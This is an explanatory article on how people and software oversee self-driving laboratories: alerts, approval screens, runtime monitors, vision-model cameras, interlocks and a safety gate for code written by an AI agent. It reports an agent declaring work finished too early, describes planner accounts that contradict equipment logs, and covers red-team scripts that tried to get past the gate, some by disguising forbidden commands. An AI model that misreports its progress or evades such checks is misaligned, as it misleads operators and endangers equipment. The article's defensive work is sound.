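The A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes and tests new materials, is supervised remotely at night. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that its robots work past midnight with nobody in the room. If a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work stops and a sleeping graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message. The student can log in from bed, check the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

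The work halts before the student responds, so a slow response to a jammed rack only delays the work. But some processes continue after the robots stop, such as a reaction that produces its own heat. A laboratory can therefore rely on this arrangement only if its experiments are safe to leave for as long as the supervisor might sleep.

A person at home also can't smell a solvent leak or wipe up a spill. The A-Lab's kind of supervision therefore needs a second person who can reach the building. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* raises a similar concern about cloud laboratories, which customers control over the internet. People who know the experiment are less able to watch it directly, so they are less likely to intervene in time.

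Unlike all the faults in Sisson's account, a wrong conclusion does not interrupt the work. Outside researchers questioned the results in the A-Lab's 2023 paper after it was published. A laboratory that calls people only for exceptions still needs to schedule time for someone to examine results that look normal.

In many designs, a person approves each campaign once and is called again if an exception arises. Liu and colleagues in Toronto intend their system to work this way, but they have not yet tested a campaign in which the system pauses at a predefined problem, calls a person, and then resumes or ends the work as that person decides. The long unattended stretch therefore does not show that the system would have called for help if something had gone badly wrong.

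### What reviewers miss

Each of these arrangements assumes that the reviewer will notice a problem, but two well-known weaknesses make this less likely. The first is that vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, declines with time. The second is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions or to overlook a problem because the system has not flagged it.

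The best-known measurements come from outside laboratory work. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, its users were more likely to miss the event than people working without an aid. They also sometimes followed the aid's wrong advice even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

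These experiments did not involve chemists reading plans, so the size of the effects may not carry over to a laboratory. But the conditions are similar, because a good planner rarely makes mistakes and approving its requests is usually correct. If one request in a hundred is bad, the reviewer should approve the other 99.

Some evidence from laboratory work also suggests that reviewers miss problems. The engineer who helped AutoLabs missed faults in its procedures despite knowing the robot well, and the trained people in the LABSHIELD tests underestimated the danger of some high-risk tasks even though they were asked to look for it. One engineer and one benchmark are not enough to establish an error rate for reviewers, but they are reason enough not to treat a person's approval as proof that a plan is safe.

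*Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* suggests that automation could make laboratories safer because people become inattentive and tired. The people who approve the automation's plans do too, which favours asking them for a few substantial decisions when they are rested rather than a long series of small ones.

Training may also help. *Driving school for self-driving labs* points out that researchers have to monitor and adjust these systems but rarely learn how. It offers a framework based on "knobs", the settings an operator can change, and "gauges", the information an operator can read. A reviewer who does not know which gauge would reveal a failed transfer has little choice but to trust the planner's account.

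### Matching the review to the risk and the pace

Tang and colleagues argue that developers should put risk control before autonomy. Until better safeguards exist, they would increase expert oversight and let agents work by themselves only on well-understood, lower-risk tasks. For critical tools, they suggest having an expert committee approve each use. They acknowledge that thorough checks slow a system down, and they do not report a trial of this policy.

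A committee might reasonably meet before a planner uses a highly toxic gas, but not before every chromatography run. Tang and colleagues also propose that an expert should validate any action supported by too little data. Under that rule, a chemist would need to validate the first heating in a new solvent, but not the hundredth heating of a familiar mixture.

A laboratory can use different kinds of approval for different parts of a campaign. One approval at the start can cover routine measurements of known samples. If the planner proposes a new mixture, a chemist reviews that plan. Opening a cylinder of toxic gas needs a separate confirmation from someone present, even if the approved plan already includes it.

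Where human review can work also depends on the speed of the experiment. The Fritz Haber Institute's *Not humans or robots, but humans and robots* (2025) summarises an argument that Christoph Scheurer and Karsten Reuter published in *Nature Catalysis*. Early self-driving laboratories for catalysts often focused on replacing people with robots that make materials. Scheurer and Reuter point out that testing the materials usually takes longer than making them, because researchers have to watch a catalyst degrade over a long period. They expect new testing procedures to save more time than automating the existing ones.

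When each round of experiments takes so long, choosing the next experiment well is especially valuable, and Scheurer and Reuter see a continuing role for people there. Reviewing that choice also adds little time, so a catalysis laboratory can have a person approve every round, even if a fast screening laboratory can't. An hour of review before a 200-hour catalyst test adds 0.5% to the total time, while an hour before each seven-minute chromatography run would leave the instrument idle for most of the day.

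### What an approval screen should show

The Toronto approval card shows the campaign limits. If the researcher denies the request, it remains a draft that the planner can revise. Osprey also lets operators edit a proposal, which is useful when a plan is sound except for one temperature.

A planner that mixes and heats chemicals needs a fuller screen. For the plan involving vial 7, it should show:

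- the researcher's original request beside the planner's version of the objective
- every substance in the vial, with its amount, concentration and hazard symbols, taken from the laboratory's records and not from the planner's summary
- the highest temperature and longest duration that the approval would allow
- any differences from the last plan that a person approved
- the result of each earlier check, including anything it left out, such as a simulation that did not calculate the heat of reaction
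- the steps that nobody can undo, and the safe way to stop partway through
- the total material and instrument time that the approval would permit, and when it expires

Differences from earlier plans should be prominent. A reviewer who has seen 30 similar plans will probably skim the next one, and a changed solvent is easy to miss on a page of familiar text.

The same principle applies when a person reviews results. Du and colleagues describe Dr. XAS, an agent that analyses X-ray spectra and shows the range of data it used, the values it held fixed, the uncertainties and the usual plots. An expert can then question a particular assumption instead of only accepting or rejecting the final number.

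If nobody answers, the software should leave the request pending. It should also look up each approval in the official record. Du and colleagues caution that an agent's memory of an approval must not replace that record. A planner's memory may contain a "yes" that the researcher gave to an earlier version of the plan.

### When to call a person

A rule for when to call a person needs a condition that software can test. The instructions for the Toronto replays included a good example. Every sample contained a known amount of a reference substance. If the reference signal fell below a set value, the planner had to treat the injection as invalid and try the well once more. After a second failure, it had to report the well as unmeasurable and leave it out. The instructions did not tell the planner to call anyone at that point, but a laboratory could easily add that step.

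The table adds other conditions, including equipment faults, which come from Sisson's account of the A-Lab. Du and colleagues recommend that a switch to a backup model be visible to the user or require approval. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* treats attempts to conceal or falsify experimental details as grounds for stopping an experiment.

| Condition | What the software does while it waits | What the person decides |
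|---|---|---|
| The planner asks for something outside the campaign limits | Holds that request and continues with approved work | Whether to approve a new version of the limits |
| The same sample fails twice | Sets the sample aside | Whether to prepare it again or leave it out |
| Several different samples fail in a row | Starts no new experiments | Whether the instrument needs repair |
| A rack jams, a sample spills or a reagent runs out | Halts the affected equipment | Whether a remote fix is possible or someone must go in |
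| A backup model replaces the usual planner | Lets the new model read data but not change anything | Whether the backup may continue the campaign |
| The planner's account contradicts the equipment's log | Suspends the planner and preserves the records | Whether to end the campaign and report the incident |

Each call should go to a named person with the authority to stop the experiment, and to a backup if that person does not reply within a set time. The message should list what has stopped and what is still running, so that someone who has just woken up can judge how urgent the problem is.

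The laboratory should also measure how long people take to respond to alerts, including at night. If a student needs 15 minutes to wake up, log in and understand the problem, an alert can save a stalled batch of samples but not a reactor that will overheat in two minutes.

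## Monitoring an experiment while it runs

A runtime monitor can step in long before a person answers an alert. To do so, it needs four things. For the hour that vial 7 spends at 60 °C, they might be:

- **A rule:** the temperature must stay below 65 °C.
- **A live state:** the latest thermometer reading and the time the thermometer took it.
- **A scope:** the rule applies from the moment the heater turns on until the vial has cooled.
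- **A response:** if the temperature reaches 65 °C, the software turns off the heater and alerts a chemist.

Applying each rule only during the relevant steps prevents needless alarms. For example, a rule that the lid must be closed makes sense during heating, but the robot could never fill the vial if the rule applied all the time.

The mildest response is to log the violation and let the experiment continue. A monitor can also modify a request, block it, or pause the experiment until a person decides what to do. Modifying a request can introduce unnoticed errors into the data. If the monitor lowers a requested temperature from 70 °C to 64 °C, the database has to record 64 °C. During a pause, some equipment, such as a stirrer or a cooling system, may have to keep running.

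The response to a fault can also depend on earlier faults. In the laboratory that *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes, the same fault twice in a row always leads to a call for human help. The software identifies a repeated fault by the type of error and the device or setting it came from. It ignores the wording of the error message because the volumes and times in it change on every attempt. It also saves the count of repeated faults, so restarting the server does not clear it.

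### Turning a written rule into a monitor

Laboratories already have many safety rules, but most are in manuals written for people. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate such rules into a form that software can check while a robot works.

One of their examples is a rule for handling hydrochloric acid: "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." Sodium hypochlorite is the active ingredient in household bleach, and mixing it with the acid releases toxic chlorine gas. The language model turns the sentence into six fields:

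| Field | Value for this rule |
|---|---|
| Type of constraint | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions in scope | Pour, transfer and mix |
| Condition | The destination must not already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block |

Conventional software then checks that every field has a permitted value and that the substances are in its registry, and it rejects any translation that fails. If the translation passes, the software creates a monitor by selecting a ready-made check for that type of constraint and filling in the details.

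Before the robot pours anything, the monitor looks up the contents of both containers. If one holds acid and the other holds hypochlorite, it blocks the pour. It identifies the conflict from a table of incompatible substances rather than by predicting the reaction. This check doesn't use a language model, so the same action in the same state always gets the same result.

This rule covers mixing but not storage. A robot could place the two bottles side by side on a shelf without triggering the monitor, and the laboratory would need a separate storage rule to prevent that.

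### How well the translated rules worked

Yang and colleagues collected 203 rules to train and test the translator. They took 71 from laboratory safety manuals, 62 from hazard statements in PubChem (a public chemical database), and 20 from chemical safety references. Experts wrote the other 50 specifically for robots. Rewording the rules produced 812 examples, and five reviewers checked the labels.

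In the main test, the translator was trained on the rules from three sources and tested on those from the fourth, with each source held out in turn. The best version scored 79.4 out of 100 for identifying the actions a rule applies to. It reproduced the exact condition only 23.1% of the time, although the scoring may have counted some equivalent conditions as different.

Yang and colleagues then used the translated rules to monitor a robot in LabUtopia, a simulated laboratory. These are the average results for four of the translators:

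| Translator | Episodes with an unsafe event | False interventions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model without extra training | 39.5% | 11.3% | 69.7% |
| Text matching without a language model | 34.2% | 8.3% | 72.4% |
| Much larger language model without extra training | 32.4% | 8.7% | 75.8% |
| Best version of LabGuard | 23.8% | 6.2% | 81.2% |

Yang and colleagues highlight a fall in the share of episodes with an unsafe event, from 39.5% to 23.8%. The robot also had monitors in the 39.5% episodes, but they were built from the untrained model's poor translations. The fall therefore measures the benefit of better translation, not of monitoring itself. Even with the best translator, nearly a quarter of episodes had an unsafe event.

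In a smaller test, the translator had seen no rules about hydrochloric acid during training. Unsafe events fell from 36.9% to 14.3%, but the test contained only nine rules.

### What the monitors missed

A separate test partly explains why unsafe events remained. Yang and colleagues replayed 100 scripted scenarios, 70 unsafe and 30 safe, to monitors built from different translations. LabGuard's monitors caught 41 of the unsafe scenarios, while monitors built from the human reviewers' labels caught 54, so imperfect translation accounts for 13 of LabGuard's 29 misses.

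Nothing caught the other 16, because LabGuard had no suitable type of monitor for them. Some required tracking the heat from a reaction. Better translation cannot help with these 16, and an engineer would have to write a new type of monitor.

LabGuard's monitors also intervened in seven of the 30 safe scenarios, and those built from the human labels intervened in four. If a false intervention halts an overnight campaign, the laboratory loses hours of work. Staff may also start to ignore the alarms or switch the monitor off.

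In ordinary simulated tasks, the safety software changed at most 0.5% of the robot's control steps. One attempt at pouring takes about 500 steps, so a rate of 0.3% means one or two changed steps per pour. The software did not reduce the success rate on any task, and on a heating task the success rate rose from 33% to 47%. The same software counted the violations in these runs, so the results omit any that it failed to detect.

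Yang and colleagues scored one pouring test independently of the active safety software. They deliberately gave the robot a poor controller, then added the safety modules separately and together. With all the modules active, successful pours rose from 10% to 40%, and violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt. The module that limits the robot's joint positions and speeds produced most of this improvement by itself, with 30% success and 0.9 violations per attempt. That module uses no chemical information, so the test is better evidence that the software can control movement than that it can translate chemical rules.

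All of these tests were simulations, and Yang and colleagues caution that they do not establish safety in a real laboratory. A simulator has an exact record of what each beaker contains, but a real laboratory often relies on its database. If the database lists water in a vial that holds bleach, the monitor will let the robot add the acid.

### Rules about time

Many rules concern what should happen over time, such as "after heating stops, the temperature must fall below 40 °C within 20 minutes". Engineers write such rules in signal temporal logic, which gives a precise meaning to words such as "always" and "eventually". It can also measure how close an experiment came to breaking a rule.

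*Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) describes how to calculate this margin. The method turns a simple condition into a number that is positive when the condition holds, such as 40 − T for "below 40 °C", where T is the temperature. For "eventually", the margin is the largest value in the period, since the condition has to hold only once. For "always", it is the smallest, since one failure breaks the rule.

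The margin of the cooling rule, starting when the heater turns off, is therefore

ρ = max (40 − T(t)), for 0 ≤ t ≤ 20 minutes.

Suppose two vials cool as follows:

| Minutes after heating stops | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vial 7, temperature (°C) | 60 | 52 | 46 | 42 | 39 |
| Vial 7, 40 − T | −20 | −12 | −6 | −2 | 1 |
| Vial 8, temperature (°C) | 60 | 56 | 52 | 49 | 46 |
| Vial 8, 40 − T | −20 | −16 | −12 | −9 | −6 |

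The largest value for vial 7 is 1, so it meets the rule with 1 °C to spare. The largest value for vial 8 is −6, so it breaks the rule by 6 °C. If the thermometer is accurate only to within 2 °C, vial 7 may also break the rule.

Rules can be combined. If vial 7 must also stay below 65 °C throughout, its margin for that rule is the smallest value of 65 − T, which is 5 °C. The vial satisfies both rules only if both margins are positive, so the combined margin is the smaller of the two, 1 °C.

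While the experiment is running, the monitor has only part of the data, so Deshmukh and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest margins still possible. After 10 minutes, the best margin so far for vial 7 is −6. If the thermometer can read down to 0 °C, a later reading could raise the margin to as much as 40. A final margin between −6 and 40 could mean either success or failure, so the rule is still undecided.

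Vial 8 also remains undecided until the 20 minutes are up, so this rule gives no early warning. A second rule could require the temperature to be below 50 °C after 10 minutes. Vial 7 would pass at 46 °C, but vial 8 would fail at 52 °C, and the monitor could call someone 10 minutes sooner.

Another gap in the cooling rule is that a vial can dip to 39 °C, heat up again and still satisfy it, because "eventually" requires only one reading below 40 °C. The laboratory could close this gap by also requiring the vial to stay below 40 °C for the next ten minutes.

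These calculations need little computing power. When Deshmukh and colleagues applied their method to simulations of vehicle systems and students' coursework, it added less than 1% to the running time. They did not test it in a laboratory, where missing readings and faulty sensors may be a bigger problem than the computing load.

### A gate that keeps watching during a wait

*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a runtime gate that uses signal temporal logic. The gate checks each request before sending it, then keeps monitoring the equipment. It is called Safe-SDL, the same name as the framework with the six-phase transaction.

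Its example rule requires that three things always hold. The temperature must not exceed a limit, a robot must not press too hard on anything, and the robot must keep a minimum distance from protected glassware. Degrees, newtons and centimetres can't be compared directly, so the gate divides each margin by a fixed scale and takes the smallest result:

m = min { (T_max − T) / s_T, (F_max − F) / s_F, (d − d_min) / s_d }.

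Here T is the temperature, F the contact force and d the distance, and each s is the scale for that quantity.

For example, a temperature of 70 °C, with a limit of 80 °C and a scale of 20 °C, gives a margin of 0.5. A force of 6 newtons, with a limit of 10 and a scale of 10, gives 0.4. A distance of 3 centimetres, with a minimum of 2 and a scale of 5, gives 0.2. The overall margin is the smallest of these, 0.2, so the distance is the most pressing concern.

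The gate acts when the margin falls below a small positive threshold, before anything has crossed a limit. With a threshold of 0.1, it would intervene if the distance shrank to 2.4 centimetres, where the margin is 0.08. The scales also affect when the gate acts, so people should review them as carefully as the limits. If the temperature scale were 200 °C instead of 20 °C, the temperature margin at 70 °C would be 0.05 and the gate would intervene.

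Monitoring matters most during waits. While vial 7 heats for an hour and then cools, the planner may send no requests, and a gate that checks only requests would have nothing to check. Zhang and colleagues specify that monitoring should continue throughout these periods, independently of the model that chooses actions, but their program outline calls the monitor once per cycle, just before the model proposes its next action. A laboratory should therefore run the monitor as a separate program, so that the model's slow reasoning can't delay a check.

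The gate also guards against stale data. Suppose the thermometer's cable comes loose at 58 °C and the software keeps showing 58 °C. A simple comparison with 65 °C would keep passing while the vial overheated. In the proposed design, each reading includes a timestamp and a quality flag, and the gate treats an old or invalid safety reading as a reason to intervene. If the software fills a gap with an estimate, the reading is still flagged as missing or stale. The gate may use a predicted temperature as extra information but not as proof that the experiment will remain safe.

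The gate responds the same way when it loses a device's heartbeat. It blocks waiting requests and puts the equipment into a safe state that people chose in advance. It then tries to recover if the equipment supports recovery, and otherwise ends the run.

Even a correct rule can take effect too late. If the thermometer takes a reading every 10 seconds and the software and heater take another 10 seconds to respond, a reactor warming by 1 °C per second could gain 20 °C before the heater responds. Zhang and colleagues note that a laboratory must measure these delays on its own hardware, along with the uncertainty of its sensors and the chance of a violation between readings.

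Zhang and colleagues have built an initial version of the underlying software, which controls devices and logs commands, but they have not yet tested the gate's safety on hardware. They propose a benchmark, L3-Bench, for those tests. The example rule also does not cover chemical, pressure or biological hazards, and they call for separate controls and human approval for these.

### Cameras that watch people and robots

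Chemist Eye, which Munguia-Galeano and colleagues built at the University of Liverpool, uses cameras to monitor the whole room. Cameras can show things that thermometers and force sensors can't detect, such as a person who has fallen. Some of the system's stations have loudspeakers and a colour camera that also measures distance. Others have an infrared camera that measures temperature at chosen places, such as a hotplate.

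A vision-language model checks the colour images for people without lab coats and people who may have collapsed. If someone isn't wearing a coat, the system stops the mobile robots and plays a spoken reminder. If the person still isn't wearing one after ten minutes, it alerts staff through Slack. If someone may have collapsed, it alerts staff immediately and asks the model where to move the robots so that they don't block the way.

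Fire detection instead uses a fixed temperature threshold, 55 °C in these tests. When an infrared camera measures a higher temperature, the system prompts the model for safer robot positions and alerts staff. Ordinary smoke detectors do not control the robots, so with only those installed, the robots might keep working beside a fire.

Munguia-Galeano and colleagues tested the system on recordings from a laboratory with three mobile robots. They simulated the fires and did not ask anyone to pretend to collapse near a moving robot. In the first tests, on 400 images, the wording of the question made a large difference. The model LLaVA-Phi3 was right 74% of the time when asked for a yes or no on whether the person wore a lab coat. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the researchers asked a series of questions and searched the answers for words such as "white" and "coat". A similar approach recognised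 possible collapses with 97% accuracy.

A further 900 images showed up to three people, sometimes partly hidden. On these, LLaVA-Phi3 missed 23% of the cases without a coat. The table shows how three models did at recognising possible collapses:

| Model | Collapsed people recognised | Other people judged correctly | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 98% | 75% | 18 seconds |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 97% | 83% | 12 seconds |
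| YOLOv8-pose, a conventional program that locates parts of the body | 63% | 98% | 0.009 seconds |

The vision-language models missed few collapses but raised many false alarms. If LLaVA-Phi3 kept the same error rate while checking one healthy person every minute for eight hours, it would raise about 80 false alarms. Requiring two alarms in a row might not help much, because someone bending over a bench can look the same a minute later.

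Munguia-Galeano and colleagues reported 97% accuracy in spotting hazards in their 2025 preprint, and 88% in the 2026 paper, which added harder images. In a laboratory with several people and crowded benches, accuracy is likely to be closer to 88%, or lower.

The models found it harder to move the robots than to spot the hazards. Given only a map, they chose acceptable positions in 2 to 6 of every 10 trials. They sometimes placed robots too close to the danger or named positions that did not exist. When the researchers first removed unsafe positions from the list, LLaVA-7B succeeded in 37 of 40 trials and GPT-4o mini in 38 of 40. Conventional software handled much of the safety work in those trials by drawing a boundary around the danger. Even with this help, LLaVA-Phi3 succeeded in only 8 of 20 accident trials.

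Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that these models are not yet trustworthy enough to make safety decisions alone, but are promising for alerting people. The models were small or inexpensive by the standards of the time, so newer ones may do better. The system is meant to supplement fire alarms and emergency shut-offs, not replace them.

Good images for testing whether a model can spot laboratory hazards are hard to get, because staging a fire or an acid spill is dangerous. In *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) instead generated 1,207 artificial images from 362 written scenarios. A model that does well on such images still needs testing with a laboratory's own cameras and lighting.

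### Choosing between rules and models

Fixed rules and vision-language models fail in different ways:

| | Monitor with fixed rules | Monitor with a vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Usually well under a second once a reading arrives | About 2 to 18 seconds per decision in the Chemist Eye tests |
| **Coverage** | Hazards that someone has written a rule for and a sensor can detect | Anything visible that the model recognises, including some events nobody listed |
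| **Consistency** | The same readings always give the same answer | The answer can change with the wording of the question |
| **Blind spots shared with the planner** | Errors in the database that both use | Mistaken beliefs about hazards that both models learned in training |

Which monitor can stop a process usually depends on speed. A rule can turn off a heater before a vision-language model finishes processing one image. The model is better suited to detecting a person lying on the floor, because a simple rule for this is hard to write and a delay of several seconds matters less.

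Adding rules extends coverage only if the laboratory has the sensors to check them. Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AEGIS* that the Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost pipetting robot, lacks the pressure sensing that some more expensive robots use to monitor how they draw up liquid. An air bubble or a partial transfer can therefore go unnoticed. Their design checks the protocol and also monitors the run for such failures.

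Cameras can fill some of these gaps, but general-purpose models are not yet good at recognising a robot's mistakes. *LabRobFail* (2026) tested four small open models, which were 47% to 60% accurate at judging whether a robot had failed and identified when the failure happened at most 14% of the time. Larger models showed a related weakness in the LABSHIELD tests, where they often overlooked transparent glassware.

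A monitor is most useful when it has information that the planner lacks. If the planner and a rule-based monitor both rely on a database that has vials 7 and 8 swapped, both will approve the wrong transfer. A barcode reader at the heater could catch the mistake. A camera could too, if the software compares the label in the image with the request rather than just asking a model whether the scene looks safe.

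A vision-language model should also judge the scene before it sees the planner's explanation, which might persuade it that a spill is only water.

A laboratory can combine model-based and rule-based monitors as it does for chemical hazard checks, by letting the model call a person or pause new work but not cancel a stop that a fixed rule has triggered.

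## Interlocks and safety filters at the device

A fixed rule can stop a heater only if the computer that runs the rule, the cable to the heater and the relay that switches the heater all work. Suppose the relay welds shut when vial 7 is at 60 °C. The monitor detects 65 °C and sends the command to turn the heater off. The controller accepts the command, but the heater stays on.

Interlocks and similar protections have to cover this case. Most are simple, and engineers used them long before self-driving laboratories existed.

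| Protection | What sets it off | What it does | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fuse or circuit breaker** | Too much electric current | Cuts the power | A heater that overheats a vial while drawing its normal current |
| **Thermal cut-out** | A fixed temperature at its own sensor | Opens the heater's circuit | Heat from a reaction, which continues without the heater |
| **Relief valve or rupture disc** | Too much pressure in the vessel | Lets gas or liquid escape, ideally into a safe vent | Pressure that rises faster than the opening can release it |
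| **Door interlock** | An open door or guard | Prevents movement behind it | A person who is already inside when the door closes |
| **Motion limit** | An arm that reaches the end of its permitted range | Stops the motors | Anything within the permitted range |
| **Watchdog timer** | No signal from the software for a set time | Puts the device in a preset state | Software that is running but sends the wrong settings |
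| **Emergency stop** | A person presses a button | Stops the dangerous movement or process | Any danger that arises when nobody is there |

Guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes two kinds of protection that laboratories often call interlocks. A trip, such as a thermal cut-out, acts to make equipment safe after detecting that it has passed a set point. An interlock in the narrow sense prevents a dangerous action from starting, as when a door switch keeps a robot from moving while the door is open. The robot can be ready to move again when the door closes, but HSE advises against trips that reset themselves unless someone has justified the automatic reset. A heater that trips at 90 °C, cools and switches itself back on may repeat this all night while the original fault remains.

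A watchdog timer can switch off a device when the software controlling it stops responding. For example, the software might have to signal a heater every five seconds, and the heater switches off after ten seconds without a signal. Without the timer, a device usually keeps its last setting when the software stops responding. The signal should come from the part of the program that controls the temperature, because a separate background task could keep sending it after the temperature control has frozen.

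An emergency stop has to work without the software. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires the function to be available at all times and to override every other function. The stop must stay in force until a person resets it by hand, and resetting it must not restart the machine. The standard does not allow an emergency stop to replace guards or other safeguards. The Toronto system's untested software stop, which only refuses new work, would not meet these requirements.

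### What the functional-safety standards require

Engineers use the term "functional safety" for protections that must act correctly to prevent harm. The main standard for electrical and electronic protections is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its companion for chemical plants and similar industries is IEC 61511. IEC (2003) describes this companion as setting requirements for safety systems that people can trust to put a process in a safe state and keep it there.

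Engineers first estimate how often a hazard would occur without protection and how serious it would be, then work out how far they need to reduce the risk. They assign part of that reduction to each protection and have to show that the protection achieves its share. IEC 61508 grades protections by safety integrity level, or SIL. The lowest level, SIL 1, allows a protection that rarely has to act to fail between one in a hundred and one in ten of the times it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter.

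Few university laboratories would certify a bench heater in this way, but the figures in HSE's guidance are useful anywhere. For an ordinary control system, not designed as a safety system, a plant may not claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, or about one every eleven years of continuous running. At that rate, a laboratory running 20 such controllers continuously would expect a dangerous failure about every seven months. When safety depends on a person responding to an alarm, HSE typically assumes that the person fails to respond correctly one time in ten, or one time in a hundred if exceptional care is taken over alarms and training.

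HSE also advises engineers to treat a control system failure as part of how an accident begins, and not to count the control system as protection against that accident. In its example, which is close to what a planner does, an automatic sequence mixes reagents, and the wrong quantities could cause an unintended reaction. Something other than that sequence then has to provide the safety. A volume check in the planner's own software would not be enough, but a feed vessel too small to hold a dangerous quantity would still give protection if all the software failed.

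Four practical rules in the guidance carry over well to a laboratory:

- **Act on the final switch.** The trip signal should directly open the contactor, the heavy switch that feeds the heater, without passing through another programmable device.
- **Fail towards safety.** Losing power or a signal should trip the protection. A valve held open by electricity and closed by a spring shuts when a cable breaks.
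- **Measure the thing itself.** A sensor on the cooling pump can show that the pump is turning when no water is flowing, so the laboratory should measure the flow.
- **Test the whole chain.** Warming the sensor until the heater actually loses power can reveal a welded contact, whereas pressing a "test" button on the controller may not.

Testing matters because a broken cut-out looks the same as a working one until it has to act. If a cut-out fails unnoticed once in 20 years on average and is tested once a year, each failure lasts half a year on average before a test finds it, so the cut-out is broken about 0.5 / 20, or 2.5%, of the time. Testing it every ten weeks lowers this to about 0.5%. HSE's rule of thumb is to test about ten times as often as the protection fails or has to act, whichever is more frequent.

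### Why three layers may be little better than one

Suppose a planner's software, a runtime monitor and a cut-out each miss 10% of dangerous overheating. If they miss different cases independently, all three fail together in

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1% of cases.

Now suppose that in 5% of cases a single fault blinds all three. They might all read the same thermometer, which has slipped out of the liquid. In the other 95% of cases, they still miss 10% each, independently. The chance that all three miss the hazard is then

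0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095,

or about 5.1%. Out of 1,000 dangerous events, about 51 get past all three layers, compared with one before.

A fourth layer that reads the same thermometer hardly helps, since about 50 events still get through. A fourth layer with its own sensor, which also misses 10%, reduces the number to about five. Spending money on separating the layers can therefore do far more good than spending it on another copy of the same check.

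Protections can share faults other than a bad sensor. One power supply may feed both the monitor and the cut-out's electronics, or one person may have set every limit from the same data sheet, using the same wrong unit. HSE warns that identical processors which check each other are extremely vulnerable to such faults. It recommends protections that use different technologies, in separate places and with separate wiring. A pressure relief valve and a temperature program are unlikely to fail for the same reason, although a fire could damage both.

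IEC 61511 has a clause on these shared faults, and the third edition of the hardware part of IEC 61508 will add requirements on them, according to IEC's summary of the changes. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for that edition.

The 5% in this example is an assumption, and a laboratory would find it hard to measure its own figure. The laboratory can still list what each layer depends on and look for dependencies that layers share.

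### A gate for code that the planner writes

A cut-out detects overheating but not the request that led to it, so it acts only when the danger is already close. A filter in front of the device can reject or correct the request earlier. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter for trapped-ion experiments, which hold charged atoms in a vacuum with electric fields and use lasers to cool and control them. The main concern is damage to the apparatus.

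Unlike the Toronto planner, the agent in this system writes its own programs. It runs on Claude Opus 4.8 and writes them for ARTIQ, software that times laser pulses and other signals to within nanoseconds. The filter checks what each program would do to the hardware, and Wang and colleagues do not try to restrict how the agent writes the code.

Every call from the agent needs a token, a single-use permission for that exact call. To get one automatically, a program must pass two checks. The filter first searches the code for forbidden constructs, such as commands that would reach the computer's operating system. It then runs the program in a simulator on another computer and records every operation it would perform. Each frequency, voltage and pulse must lie within limits the laboratory set for that device. If the simulator is unreachable, the filter blocks the program and leaves the decision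 to a person.

An operator has to issue the token for sensitive actions, mainly those that could cause irreversible damage, and for instruments outside the simulation. Unlike the automatic tokens, operator-issued tokens can allow a set number of repeats, and the operator can revoke them.

Wang and colleagues give the agent no control over two especially hazardous devices. The filter rejects any program that operates either a valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber or that valve's high-voltage supply. The oven that supplies atoms to the trap runs from a separate power supply that the agent is not connected to. The second arrangement is stronger because it does not depend on the filter working correctly.

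An ARTIQ program can measure an ion and choose its next pulse from the result. In the simulator, the light detector always returns zero, so the simulation follows only one of the possible paths. The filter therefore rejects programs in which it recognises such a choice. A chemistry script that heats harder if a reading is low would pose the same problem, because a check that tried only a normal reading would never reach the extra heating.

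### What happened on the apparatus

At Duke University, the agent worked with two real ions, a calcium ion and a calcium-containing molecular ion. It wrote the programs for a full five-stage calibration from short instructions and some facts about the equipment. It cooled the ions' shared motion almost to the lowest energy that quantum mechanics allows. Its first version of one cooling step took about 80 milliseconds. When the operator asked for a shorter version, it rewrote the step to take 19 milliseconds.

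The agent then tried to cancel magnetic noise from the 60 Hz mains supply, which disrupts the quantum state that the experiment uses. Without compensation, the signal first collapsed after about 180 microseconds. When the agent generated a cancelling waveform on a second instrument, the state lasted about 1.5 milliseconds. The operator had to intervene repeatedly, because the agent kept adjusting an approach that had stopped improving and declared the work finished too early. The filter could not have caught these mistakes, because an experiment can stay within every hardware limit while making no progress.

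At the University of Maryland, the group connected the same software to the live control hardware of a second experiment, with no ions in the trap. This showed that the interface and the filter worked there, but not that the agent could run the physics experiment. The filter was also attacked there, with 1,932 scripts and about 250 tests of its internal connections.

The filter rejected every direct attempt to push a declared device past its limit. It also caught excessive values that were written in different units, placed inside recorded pulse sequences or built up over a loop. Nobody managed to use a token twice or forge the log.

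The filter approved all 631 realistic calibration programs among the scripts, but its true rate of false interventions could still be as high as about 0.5%. The result also excludes legitimate programs that choose a pulse based on a measurement, which the filter rejects by design. Wang and colleagues have not yet collected a long record of ordinary use.

Some attacks did get through. QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, a summary from the Maryland laboratory, reports that the filter correctly blocked every unsafe or disallowed request. That is accurate only for requests within the filter's scope. The preprint lists three gaps that remain open:

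- A script can hide a forbidden command by writing it in a form that the first check does not recognise.
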